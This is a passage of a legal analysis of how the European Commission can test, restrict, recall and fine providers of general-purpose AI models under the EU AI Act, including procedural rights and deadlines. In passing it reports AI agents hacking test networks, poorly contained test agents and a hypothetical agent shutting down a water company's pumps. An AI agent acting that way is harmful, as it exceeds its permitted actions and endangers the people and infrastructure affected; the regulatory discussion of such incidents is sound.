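A provider's most serious worry is that the weights will leak. Anyone who copies Birch's weights can run the model without paying and remove its safeguards through further training. The provider could sue the EU for damages, but no court could get the weights back. Since Article 55 requires providers to protect their models against theft, a provider might also point out that each additional place with access to the weights makes theft more likely.

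The safeguards against this are uneven. Experts have specific security duties, and the Commission can request only access that suits the purpose of the evaluation. The regulation refers to "access to model weights", not to a copy, so the testers could work on the provider's own servers, but it does not require this. It also sets no security standard for the Commission's own systems beyond the general confidentiality and cybersecurity duties in Article 78 of the Act.

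Another worry is that providers have no procedure for contesting the terms of access before they must comply. They can ask for more time and raise concerns in a structured dialogue, if there is one. They can also ask the EU courts to annul the access decision, since it is a formal decision of the Commission. However, the decision still applies during the case unless a judge suspends it, and a provider that does not comply risks a fine.

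This arrangement makes sense because, if every objection paused the process, a provider could keep selling a dangerous model for months while lawyers argued over details such as the number of prompts. Wrongly granting API access does little harm, and a court can deal with it later. The argument is weaker for weights, where the harm could be permanent. A short objection period for weights alone would delay the Commission only slightly.

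A provider could also argue that the regulation goes further than the Act, although an implementing act may only fill in details. Article 92 mentions access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights, hosting infrastructure or the access that employees have. The Commission would answer that "further appropriate technical means" is broad, and that weights are a more obvious example of it than source code, since they determine what a model can do. That is probably the better reading for weights, but it is less certain for hosting infrastructure, which is not part of the model.

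### Voluntary access and the first use of Article 92

Before August 2026, EU bodies could examine an unreleased or restricted model only if its developer agreed. The best-known example is Mythos, a series of Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic announced the first one in April and released it only to selected organisations. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked Virkkunen to secure access for ENISA, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic agreed in principle in June, but ENISA did not get access until September.

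Accounts of the delay differ because they start from different dates. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) gives three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners, while Clubic gives five months from the April announcement. OpenAI was much faster. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September.

Anthropic's slowness shows how long access to a model can take when a company is free to set the timetable, though not that the company resisted EU supervision. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes negotiations with Brussels over a model that only a limited number of approved organisations could use. Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the AI Office's powers took effect,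 as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

ENISA's tests are not evaluations under Article 92. ENISA has no power to enforce the AI Act, and a company that gives it access to a model can set conditions that Article 2 of the Procedural Regulation would not allow in an evaluation. The Commission plans to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how providers should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The Action Plan states that the guidance will not create new obligations.

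The Commission does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. It told Bloomberg that it had only sent requests for information, but it was talking about OpenAI and Anthropic, and it does not have to announce an evaluation. The Office would have had to consult the AI Board before an evaluation, and Uuk's account of the Board's November meeting mentions no such consultation.

In November the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers report about their computing power and test results, according to Uuk. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. Permanent teams would probably need a new law, since Article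 92 allows access only to evaluate a particular model.

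## Ordering a provider to act: commitments, corrective measures and market bans

A poor test result does not by itself oblige a provider to change anything. To require stronger safeguards or take a model off the market, the Commission has to use Article 93 of the AI Act. On 11 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before. It has not announced any measure under Article 93 so far.

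### The three measures

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, allows the Commission to request the following from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level"
- restriction of the model's supply on the market, its withdrawal or its recall.

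The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request for measures. The Future of Life Institute points out that Article 93, unlike the articles on information and access, does not itself state a duty to comply. It traces that duty to the general obligation to cooperate in Article 53(3). The AI Office may, but need not, hold a structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure, and Article 93 does not require it to consult the AI Board.

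A compliance order works well when a required document is missing. If Birch's provider had never published its training summary, the Commission could set a date for publishing it. It could also order the provider to give the medical software firm the documentation it needs.

The Commission can order mitigation only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised concern about a serious risk. It does not have to prove a breach. After the hypothetical evaluation of Birch's hacking ability, for example, it could ask the provider to improve its filters or protect the weights better. It could not base an order on a newspaper report, a qualified alert, the provider's own results or ENISA's tests of Mythos.

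Article 93 requires only that a restriction, withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". As worded, it does not require the Commission to evaluate the model or find an infringement first. The EU's general principle of proportionality still applies, so a court would be unlikely to accept a withdrawal if a better filter would have solved the problem.

### The gap over Article 55

The compliance measure does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. But both Christoph and the Future of Life Institute describe the measure as if it covered all of a provider's obligations.

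Suppose an agent running on Birch shuts down a water company's pumps, and Birch's provider does not report it. The Commission can probably fine the provider for breaching Article 55, and it can request information to find out what happened. But it cannot use the compliance measure to make the provider fix its reporting procedures. It could order mitigation only after an evaluation, and testing the model would reveal little about how the provider handles incidents. The Commission could restrict Birch until the provider complied, but that would be a drastic response to a failure to report.

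The Commission might argue that the duty to cooperate fills the gap, because it is in Article 53 and a provider that neglects Article 55 is not cooperating. That reading would make the list of articles in Article 93 almost meaningless, and a court would probably read the list strictly because a provider that ignores a measure can be fined. Lawmakers may have wanted the AI Office to test a model before prescribing safeguards, which makes sense for technical questions but less so for overdue reports.

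The gap matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because Bloomberg's sources described a possible failure to assess risks, which would fall under Article 55. The Commission cannot order the companies to contain their test agents better unless it evaluates the models concerned. It could still threaten a fine or a restriction, or persuade them to offer commitments.

### Taking a model off the market

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. If those definitions were applied to models, withdrawal would mean ending further supply, and recall would mean ending use by people who already have the model.

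#### Models that run on the provider's servers

If customers reach a model through an API, the provider can do both by blocking access from the EU. The provider would also have to use its contracts to stop cloud companies from reselling the model there. It could restore access within hours if a court overturned the order.

A ban would also harm other companies. The medical software firm would lose the model its product runs on, and its customers would lose the product. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, raised this problem when it objected to interim measures against models. The Commission can limit the harm by restricting the model instead of banning it. For example, it could give existing customers three months to switch, have the provider turn off agent functions, or limit access to the strongest hacking abilities to vetted organisations,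 as Anthropic did voluntarily with Mythos.

An order to withdraw a model has no effect if nobody outside the company has it. This may apply to the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case, although according to Cornelißen the Commission would not comment on which versions were available in the EU. If they were unreleased, only restricting their future release would have any effect.

#### Models with public weights

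Suppose Birch's provider publishes the weights in March, and an evaluation raises serious concern in June. The provider can delete its download page, ask hosting platforms to remove their copies, and warn users, but it cannot delete copies on other people's computers. Common open-source licences are irrevocable, so it may also be unable to withdraw permission to use those copies.

The Commission has little power over anyone but providers. Article 93 applies only to them, so the Commission cannot use it to order a hosting platform or a user to delete a copy of Birch. The authorities that supervise AI systems could act against a recruitment tool built on Birch, but that would not stop a criminal who runs the model on a private server.

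CCIA Europe argues that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models. That is largely true once a model is published, but the provider can still take some steps, and the words "necessary and appropriate" should limit an order to those. The European Union took a similar approach in the Digital Omnibus when it banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. According to a recital on that ban, what counts as a reasonable corrective measure depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open source.

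Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, so the Commission has to act before publication if it wants to keep control of the risk. It could restrict the release of the weights and leave the API running. If the concern turned out to be unfounded, the provider would only have lost some time.

### Binding commitments

During a structured dialogue, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Alder's provider cannot use this route, because Alder is not a model with systemic risk. Birch's provider could not use it to settle a dispute about its copyright policy.

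Christoph compares the procedure to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by changing its conduct, without the Commission formally finding that it broke the law. Avoiding that finding is a large part of what a provider gains, and anyone who later sued it for damages could not rely on one. The provider also drafts the terms, so it can choose a safeguard it already knows how to build.

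In return, the provider accepts duties that the Commission might not have been able to impose. Article 93(3) does not require an evaluation, so commitments can cover Article 55 matters that a compliance order cannot. A company that believes the Act does not apply to tests of unreleased models would lose much of the practical benefit of that position by promising to change how it runs those tests.

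The provider should negotiate an end date for its commitments, because Article 93 does not set one and a commitment written for one model may make little sense for its successor. Under the Omnibus, the provider of an AI system can ask the AI Office to reopen a case if the facts change. The Procedural Regulation allows the Commission to reopen cases about models, but does not mention requests from providers.

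The wording of the commitments determines whether anyone can check them. "Birch's provider will strengthen its safeguards against hacking" is too vague to check. A more useful commitment would be for the provider to ensure that by 31 March 2027 the released version succeeds in no more than one of 300 attempts to hack the AI Office's test network, and to repeat the test after every major update. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. The Act requires the Office to publish its commitment decisions about AI systems, but Article 93 contains no such duty for models, so outsiders may not be able to judge the commitments for themselves.

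#### What happens if a provider breaks a commitment

If a provider breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case, but it is less clear whether it can fine the provider for the breach itself. For AI systems, the Digital Omnibus expressly allows broken commitments to be punished with both fines and periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies. For models, the Commission's text of Article 101 lists failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93" as a ground for fines but does not mention commitments.

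The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is such a measure. Article 6(2) of the Procedural Regulation gives this argument some support, because it refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", the paragraph on commitments. However, the same sentence lists binding commitments separately, so the reference is probably a mistake for Article 93(1). The provider could also reply that it offered the commitment and the Commission never requested it. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined the provider for the underlying breach of Article 55, or if it requested a measure and fined the provider for ignoring it.

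Periodic penalties would solve the problem. But Uuk (2026) pointed out in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission could impose them on model providers, or how high they could be. The final regulation mentions them only in its rules on time limits.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation lets the Commission act before it has established an infringement. It may order interim measures by decision if all of these conditions apply:

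- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects
- there is a prima facie infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight
- the Commission has not yet opened proceedings that could lead to a fine.

The measures may include keeping a model off the market. Suppose Birch is available only through an API, but its provider plans to publish the weights in five days. A whistleblower then sends the AI Office documents showing that the provider never assessed what people could do with the weights after removing the safeguards. The Commission could order the provider to hold back the weights while it investigates.

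The condition that proceedings have not yet opened is odd, because a serious danger may emerge halfway through a case. Uuk called it arbitrary and asked the Commission to drop it and to state expressly that the clause covers models already on the market. The final clause keeps the condition from the March draft, which PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* quoted, and still does not mention models already on the market. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it will no longer be able to use Article 5(3) for the conduct in those cases, but it could still use Article 93.

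#### Comparison with other EU laws

The Commission wrote Article 5(3) itself, in an implementing act. The European Parliament and the member states put the equivalent powers over online platforms into legislation, in Article 70 of the Digital Services Act (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*) and Article 24 of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers" (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*).

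| | Procedural Regulation, Article 5(3) | Digital Services Act, Article 70 | Digital Markets Act, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created the power | The Commission | Parliament and member states | Parliament and member states |
| When it applies | Before proceedings open | During proceedings | During proceedings |
| Risk required | Serious damage to health, safety or other public interests | Serious damage to users | Serious and irreparable damage to users |
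| Evidence required | Prima facie infringement | Prima facie infringement | Prima facie infringement |
| Duration | No limit stated | A specified period, renewable | A specified period, renewable |

According to Recital 142 of the Digital Services Act, interim measures are meant to prevent developments that a final decision could hardly reverse, and should last only for a specified period. Publishing a model's weights is one such development. But Article 5(3) sets no time limit, so a provider could face a temporary ban with no end date.

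#### Does the Act support the power?

The European Commission based the Procedural Regulation on two provisions of the Act. Article 92(6) lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) lets it set them for proceedings that can end in a fine. Neither provision mentions interim measures, and an order made before proceedings open is hard to describe as an arrangement for those proceedings.

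CCIA Europe argued that the clause goes beyond the Act, which in its view grants such powers only for AI systems, and asked the Commission to remove it. The platform laws support this objection, because lawmakers included an interim-measures power in those laws but not in the AI Act's rules for models, and did not add one when they amended the Act in July 2026.

The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model without opening proceedings, a possibility mentioned in the recitals of the Procedural Regulation. On that view, Article 5(3) protects providers by adding urgency and a prima facie infringement as conditions. The Commission could also rely on Article 88, which gives it exclusive powers to enforce Chapter V (Springlex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Court of Justice implied a power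 in this way in *Camera Care* (1980), when it held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation then in force did not mention them.

Uuk supports the power mainly for practical reasons. He argues that it follows from the precautionary principle in EU law, and that failures in a model can spread quickly to the companies and people who use it. These are good arguments for having the power, but they do not show that the Commission could create it without the legislators.

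Whether an interim order would survive in court probably depends on what the Commission orders. An order that stops the sale of a released model, or holds back its weights, has a good chance because it is close to the restriction that Article 93 already allows. Orders to preserve logs or redo a safety test would be much more vulnerable, because Article 93 does not cover them unless they fall under one of its other two measures. Interim orders about a model that has never been on the market would also raise the disputed question of whether the duties apply yet. The Commission could reduce the risk by basing its order on both Article 93 and Article 5(3). This would also strengthen its position if the provider ignored the order, since Article 101 mentions only measures under Article 93.

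#### The right to a hearing

CCIA Europe also objected that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. If the Commission kept the clause, the association wanted it to add that right and to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Article 94 of the Act makes the omission less serious because it extends the procedural rights in the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation to model providers. These normally include at least ten working days to comment before a decision. In urgent cases the authority may decide first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

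Urgent measures can be slow when a full hearing must come first. In June 2026 the Commission ordered interim measures against Meta in a competition case about rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. It had opened the investigation in December 2025 and set out its objections in February and April, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. Six months is fast for a competition case but far too slow to stop a release planned within days. Steptoe adds that the Commission has rarely used its power to order interim measures because the standard of proof is fairly high.

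### Choosing between dialogue, commitments, an order and interim measures

The European Commission prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues. Its other tools make sense when these talks are too slow or the provider does not do what it promised.

| Tool | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | It is quick to start, and the AI Office needs no proof of a breach | The provider can delay while it keeps selling the model |
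| Binding commitments | They can cover Article 55 without an evaluation, and the provider is unlikely to challenge terms it proposed | They are only for systemic risks, and the penalty for breaking them is uncertain |
| Compliance order | It sets a clear task and a deadline, such as publishing a training summary | It does not cover Article 55 |
| Mitigation order | It applies even if the provider has broken no rule | The Commission has to evaluate the model first |
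| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | It can end the supply of a dangerous model | It harms downstream companies and does little once the weights are public |
| Interim measures | They can prevent harm that nobody could reverse later | Their legal basis is open to challenge, and they are available only before proceedings open |

If a provider contains its test agents poorly, commitments look like the best choice, provided it is willing to accept specific terms. The AI Office should set a deadline for the talks and prepare an evaluation in the meantime, because without an evaluation it could not order better safeguards if the talks failed. If the provider announces that it will publish the model's weights, the Office has to decide on interim measures before the release date, even if the talks are going well.

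## From preliminary findings to a decision: the provider's defence

Commitments and corrective measures change what a provider does in future, but to punish it for past conduct, the Commission has to open proceedings that can end in a fine. Chapters III and IV of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 of 20 July 2026* (the Procedural Regulation) set out the procedure. The Commission has not yet announced any such proceedings. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely to face the first.

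### Opening proceedings

Article 5(2) lets the Commission request information, test models and request measures before it opens proceedings against a company. Its August letters were an example. A company can spend months answering such letters without knowing whether the Commission suspects it of anything.

Article 5 sets few conditions for opening a case. It does not specify how strong the suspicion must be, or require a formal decision, an announcement or an end date. The Commission normally announces when it opens a competition case, and would probably do the same here.

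Opening a case rules out interim measures under Article 5(3) and restarts the time limit for a fine. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision. The provider still cannot see the evidence. The political effect may be larger than the legal one. Bloomberg reported that formal probes could escalate tensions with the United States, whose president, Donald Trump, accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

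### The findings and the written reply

Article 101(2) of the Act requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard before imposing a fine. These findings resemble the statement of objections in an EU competition case. In the WhatsApp case, for example, Meta had the right to respond to that statement, which did not settle the outcome, according to European Interest's *Commission sets out its preliminary view that Meta breached EU antitrust rules*.

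The minimum content of the findings comes from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because neither the Act nor the Procedural Regulation lists what they must contain. Article 41 of the Charter gives everyone the right to see their file, to receive reasons for a decision, and to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must be able to comment on the facts alleged and on the documents the Commission uses. Findings about Birch would therefore have to identify the conduct, the dates, the provisions concerned and the evidence.

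For the same reason, the Commission cannot add an accusation in its final decision. Suppose the Commission's preliminary findings say that Birch's provider failed to test the model before release. In its reply, the provider proves that it did test Birch, but also reveals a serious incident that it never reported. To fine the provider for not reporting the incident, the Commission would have to send new findings and let the provider answer them.

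The provider does not have to reply. If it does, its reply, which the regulation calls written observations, must meet these requirements:

- The Commission must allow at least 21 days, up from 14 in the March draft that CMS described.
- The reply may have no more than 50 A4 pages, with at most 4,700 characters per page and text of at least 12 points.
- It must be in an official EU language. Evidence stays in its original language, with a translation if that is not an EU language.
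- It must come with written proof that the people who submit it may act for the provider.

Fifty full pages hold 235,000 characters, or nearly 40,000 words. That is plenty for a dispute about a missing training summary but could be tight for a case about several models and dozens of incidents. The Commission's findings have no page limit. A provider can make a reasoned request for more time, but the regulation does not provide for extra pages.

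Annexes do not count towards the 50 pages as long as they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. Birch's provider could annex the records of its 100 longest test runs. Annexing a 30-page essay on why the Commission's tests were flawed would be risky, because that is argument. For evidence that changes constantly, such as a live feed from the provider's monitoring system, the Commission decides how and for how long the provider shares it.

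The reply must be succinct, but also "correct, complete and not misleading", and a mistake in it could lead to a fine. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission could read the quoted words on their own and apply them to the provider's reply. The provider would argue for the more natural reading, that the whole clause concerns Article 91 requests.

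### Counting the 21 days

Two sets of rules determine the last day for a reply. The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71 of the Council of 3 June 1971* (1971) sets the general rules for periods and dates throughout EU law. Article 12 of the Procedural Regulation makes one exception, under which a period starts on the next working day after the event rather than on the next day.

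Suppose Birch's provider receives the findings on Friday 5 March 2027 and has the minimum of 21 days.

1. The period starts on Monday 8 March, the next working day.
2. Weekends and holidays count, because the regulation sets the limit in days and not in working days. Day 21 is Sunday 28 March, which is Easter Sunday.
3. A period that would end on a weekend or public holiday continues to the end of the next working day.
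4. Easter Monday is a holiday in the European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 23 de julio de 2025* (2025), which fixes its staff holidays for 2027. The provider therefore has until midnight on Tuesday 30 March.

Holidays in the provider's own country probably do not affect the deadline for its reply. Regulation 1182/71 refers to the holidays of the member state or institution "in which action is to be taken", and the provider files its reply with the Commission.

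In practice the deadline is earlier, because a document counts as received on the day the Commission sends its acknowledgement. The Commission is also closed on Maundy Thursday and Good Friday, so its staff will be away from 25 to 29 March. If the provider uploads its reply late on Wednesday 24 March, the acknowledgement may not come until Tuesday 30 March, the last day. If the provider uploads it late on that Tuesday, the acknowledgement will probably come on Wednesday 31 March, a day after the deadline.

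The loose wording of Article 7(2) makes this worse. It requires the provider to "send" its observations within the time limit, but lets the Commission disregard information "received" afterwards. A provider that uploads its reply at 10 p.m. on the last day has arguably met its obligation, yet the Commission could still ignore its defence. A court would probably be reluctant to accept that, since the Commission must acknowledge a reply without delay and respect the right to be heard. Birch's provider should still file by the morning of 24 March.

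If digital transmission is impossible or exceedingly difficult, the provider may use registered mail, and if that fails too, hand delivery. Paper documents count as received on the day of delivery. The annex to the regulation requires them to be printed on one side only, without glue or binding.

### Access to the file

The provider can request access to the file only after it receives the preliminary findings. Until then, it has to infer what evidence there is from the Commission's questions. How much it can see after that depends on who reads the documents.

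| Material | The provider and its staff | Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that the findings mention | Yes, without the confidential parts | Yes, in full |
| Other documents on the file | Only in exceptional cases, in a non-confidential version | Yes, in full |
| Documents whose disclosure would harm their owner too much, even under strict terms | A redacted version if the findings mention them | The Commission may refuse access or redact parts |
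| Internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board, the Advisory Forum, the Scientific Panel and national authorities | No, unless the Commission discloses them to prove an infringement | No, unless the Commission discloses them to prove an infringement |

The provider chooses the outside team and gives the Commission their names in advance. No team member may be an employee of the provider when the Commission adopts the decision setting the terms of disclosure. The team may not share the documents or their contents with anyone who has not signed those terms, including their own client. The Commission can send the documents electronically or require the team to read them at its premises.

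The terms also apply when experts change jobs. If a member of the team goes to work for the provider, or for another company on the same markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it, they must promptly tell the Commission the terms of the new relationship. They must also confirm that they no longer have the documents. These duties do not prohibit them from taking the job. The regulation puts the duty to report on the provider as well, which makes little sense if the expert has joined a competitor, because the provider may not know what is in the contract.

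These conditions are routine for lawyers but could deter specialists in testing AI models, because nearly every employer in that field is a provider or works for one. The regulation also requires outside experts to be companies, company employees or people in a comparable situation, so it is unclear whether a university professor qualifies.

Article 8(11) weakens the arrangement by letting the Commission give access to redacted documents instead of giving the outside team full access, to avoid a disproportionate delay or administrative burden. Redaction takes work too, so the exception may rarely save much time. But it allows the Commission to withhold the full documents for convenience, which is hard to reconcile with the general rule.

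#### Why the provider's engineers may never see the key evidence

In the invented evaluation of Birch, the version without refusals broke into the test network 40 times out of 100. Suppose the preliminary findings rely on that result. The security firm that ran the tests considers its attack scripts a business secret, so the engineers receive a report without the scripts or the plan of the network. The Commission had also told the provider to switch off logging, so the provider has no record of its own.

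The engineers suspect that the testers left a working password in the network by mistake, which would make many of the 40 successes meaningless. The provider's outside expert can check the full report for this. But if the expert finds something odd, they cannot show it to the engineers and ask what it means. The expert can only ask general questions, such as how Birch's agents usually treat a file of stored passwords, and use the answers in their own analysis. They might therefore miss an error that an engineer who has worked on Birch for two years might see in minutes.

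There are good reasons to keep engineers out. If the Commission opened cases against both OpenAI and Anthropic, it might put one company's replies in the other's file as evidence of normal industry practice. Those replies would probably describe how each company protects its models, and neither would want its competitor's engineers to read them. The Commission's test questions would also be much less useful if providers could train their models on them.

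Article 41 of the Charter allows limits on access to the file to protect confidentiality and business secrecy. In its recitals, the European Commission undertakes to weigh, for each document, the need to disclose it against the harm to the person who submitted it. Under *Hoffmann-La Roche*, the Commission may not rely on a document against a company if withholding it prevents the company from making its views known.

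Access for outside experts is probably enough when the secret is a competitor's sales figures, which an economist can analyse without the client's help. It is less clear that this is enough when the evidence is a technical test of the provider's own model. Within one week of receiving access, the outside team can ask the Commission for a non-confidential version that the provider's engineers may read, or for permission to show the document to more outside advisers. The Commission may agree only if this is indispensable to the right to be heard.

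#### Evidence in the provider's favour

Tests that find no problem could be the hardest evidence for a provider to obtain. If the testers had concluded that Birch's safeguards worked, and the Commission based its case on something else, it might treat the test report as an internal document and keep it out of the file. The Commission's 2005 notice on access to the file in competition cases gives companies access to the results and methods of studies that the Commission orders. The Procedural Regulation contains no such rule, but the Charter supports the same access, because the file is of little use to a company that sees only the evidence against it.

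A provider might also never read the qualified alert that led to its case unless the findings mention it, because the right of access does not cover the Scientific Panel's internal documents and correspondence.

A court can annul the Commission's decision if the Commission mishandles the file. In *Solvay* (2011), the Court of Justice annulled a competition decision because the Commission had not given the company access to the file and had later lost some of the documents. The company only had to show that the lost documents might have been useful to its defence, not that they would have changed the outcome.

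#### Confidentiality claims and the calendar

The Commission tells people and companies whose documents it has obtained that it may give the accused provider access to them. Anyone who voluntarily submits a document agrees to this. The medical software firm that complained about Birch should therefore leave out of its complaint anything it would not want the provider's lawyers to read. The regulation has no special rule for whistleblowers. Even if the Commission removes a whistleblower's name, a document that only three people had could identify the whistleblower.

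When the owner of information claims that it is confidential, the Commission can set a deadline for the owner to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each redaction. If the owner does not do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it informs the owner, who has one week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure, at least one week after it notifies the owner, so that the owner has time to ask the EU courts to stop the disclosure. The same rules protect the accused provider's documents when the Commission wants to put them in another company's file.

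Some of these rules, as worded, cover only information that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under Article 5(1), but the Commission will often obtain its best evidence through information requests before it opens a case. The general duty of confidentiality in Article 78 of the Act still covers this earlier evidence, and the sensible reading is that the detailed rules also apply once the Commission uses it in proceedings.

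All of this must happen before the reply is due. Birch's provider, which received the findings on 5 March, asks for the file on Monday 8 March. If the Commission needs a week to adopt the terms of disclosure, the outside team starts reading on 15 March and has until about 22 March to request versions for the engineers. The Commission must then ask the documents' owners to agree, but its offices close on 25 March. The engineers could easily receive the documents after the provider's reply is due on 30 March.

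The provider should therefore ask for more time when it requests the file. It would have a strong argument, because Article 13 requires the Commission to consider the right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit. An extension until two weeks after the team receives full access would be reasonable, and would delay the case very little if the investigation had already taken a year.

### A decision without an oral hearing

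The provider has no right to defend itself in person. Article 101 of the Act gives the provider "an opportunity to be heard", and the Procedural Regulation provides for this only in writing.

EU competition procedure gives companies more rights of defence than the AI Act procedure does. Under Regulation 773/2004, a company that receives a statement of objections has at least four weeks to reply and can request an oral hearing in its reply. An independent hearing officer runs the hearing and can allow the company, the Commission's officials and national authorities to ask each other questions. The hearing officer also settles many disputes about access to the file. In an AI Act case, the Commission both brings the case and decides such disputes.

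Competition law also requires the Commission to consult a committee of national authorities before it imposes a fine. The AI Act has no such step for a fine on a model provider. The Commission informs the AI Board of fines "as appropriate".

The lack of an oral hearing probably does not breach the Charter, since the EU courts have generally accepted that people can exercise the right to be heard in writing. The Commission's procedural rules for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act do not provide for an oral hearing either. But AI cases may depend on whether a test measured what the testers thought it measured, and a meeting between the testers and the provider's engineers could settle that faster than an exchange of documents. The regulation does not prevent the Commission from holding such a meeting, and a provider that disputes a test should ask for one.

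### Closing and reopening a case

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. When a downstream provider's complaint led to the proceedings, the Commission must first let the complainant comment. The medical software firm could then point out, for example, that Birch's provider had still not sent the documentation it promised. Whistleblowers and the Scientific Panel have no equivalent right.

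A closed case can come back. Article 6(2) mentions four situations in which the Commission may reopen it:

- measures that the provider took have not worked
- the provider has broken a binding commitment
- the Commission based its decision on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risks of the model have changed significantly at EU level.

The list is not exhaustive, since the article introduces it with "including". The last ground is unusual because the provider may have done nothing wrong since the case closed. Suppose the Commission closed a case about Birch's safety tests, and two years later researchers found a new way to make Birch attack hospitals. The Commission could reopen the case, but it could still fine the provider only for a breach, and only within the time limit.

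### How long the Commission has to impose a fine

The AI Act does not set a time limit for the Commission to fine a breach. *Recital 169*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls only for "appropriate limitation periods". Article 10 of the Procedural Regulation sets the period at five years from the day of the conduct. If a breach continues, as when a provider never publishes its training summary, the five years start only when it stops, so the provider cannot avoid a fine by waiting.

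Any step the Commission takes for its investigation or proceedings restarts the five-year limitation period. Such steps include requests for information, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The Commission can therefore restart the period with a letter, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in the Court of Justice.

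Suppose Birch's provider gives an incorrect answer to a request for information on 15 September 2026. The last dates in this example may be off by a day or so, because the rules leave some doubt about the exact day a period of years ends.

| Date | What happens | Last date for a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | The provider gives the incorrect answer | 15 September 2031 |
| 5 March 2030 | The Commission asks about the answer | 5 March 2035 |
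| 6 February 2034 | The Commission invites the provider to a structured dialogue | 15 September 2036, when the ten years end |
| 19 March 2035 to 19 March 2038 | The provider challenges a fine in court | 15 September 2039 |

The three years in court matter if the provider wins. If the Court annuls the fine because the Commission wrongly refused access to a document, the Commission could correct the mistake and impose a new fine until September 2039, 13 years after the incorrect answer.

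The same calculation applies to the hacking incidents of July 2026, assuming that the Act covers them. The deadline for a fine was originally in July 2031. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic that Bloomberg dates to October moved it to October 2031, and the further questions that ECO reported on 6 November moved it to November 2031. Proceedings in December or January would move it again, but not beyond July 2036 unless a case went to court.

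Article 10 does not state whether a request about one breach restarts the limitation period for another, for example whether a question about copyright restarts the period for a failure to report an incident. A provider would argue that it does not, and legal certainty favours that view. The article also leaves unclear which court cases suspend the period. It refers to "the decision of the Commission", which most naturally means the decision to impose a fine, but the Commission might argue that a challenge to an access decision has the same effect.

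Under Article 11, the Commission has another five years to collect a fine once it is final. Steps to enforce payment restart that period, which has no ten-year maximum. The period pauses while the provider has extra time to pay or a court has suspended payment.

#### Periodic penalty payments

Articles 10 and 11 refer several times to periodic penalty payments, although nothing in the Act clearly allows the Commission to impose them on model providers. In the European Commission's text, Article 101(1) first grants a power to impose fines, then mentions a "fine or periodic penalty payment" only in the sentence on how to set the amount.

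The Digital Services Act does provide for these payments. In July 2026 the Commission ordered the shopping platform AliExpress to submit an action plan by 20 October or risk having to make them, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). Articles 10 and 11 are so similar to the limitation rules in that law that the Commission probably copied the text from there, including the phrase.

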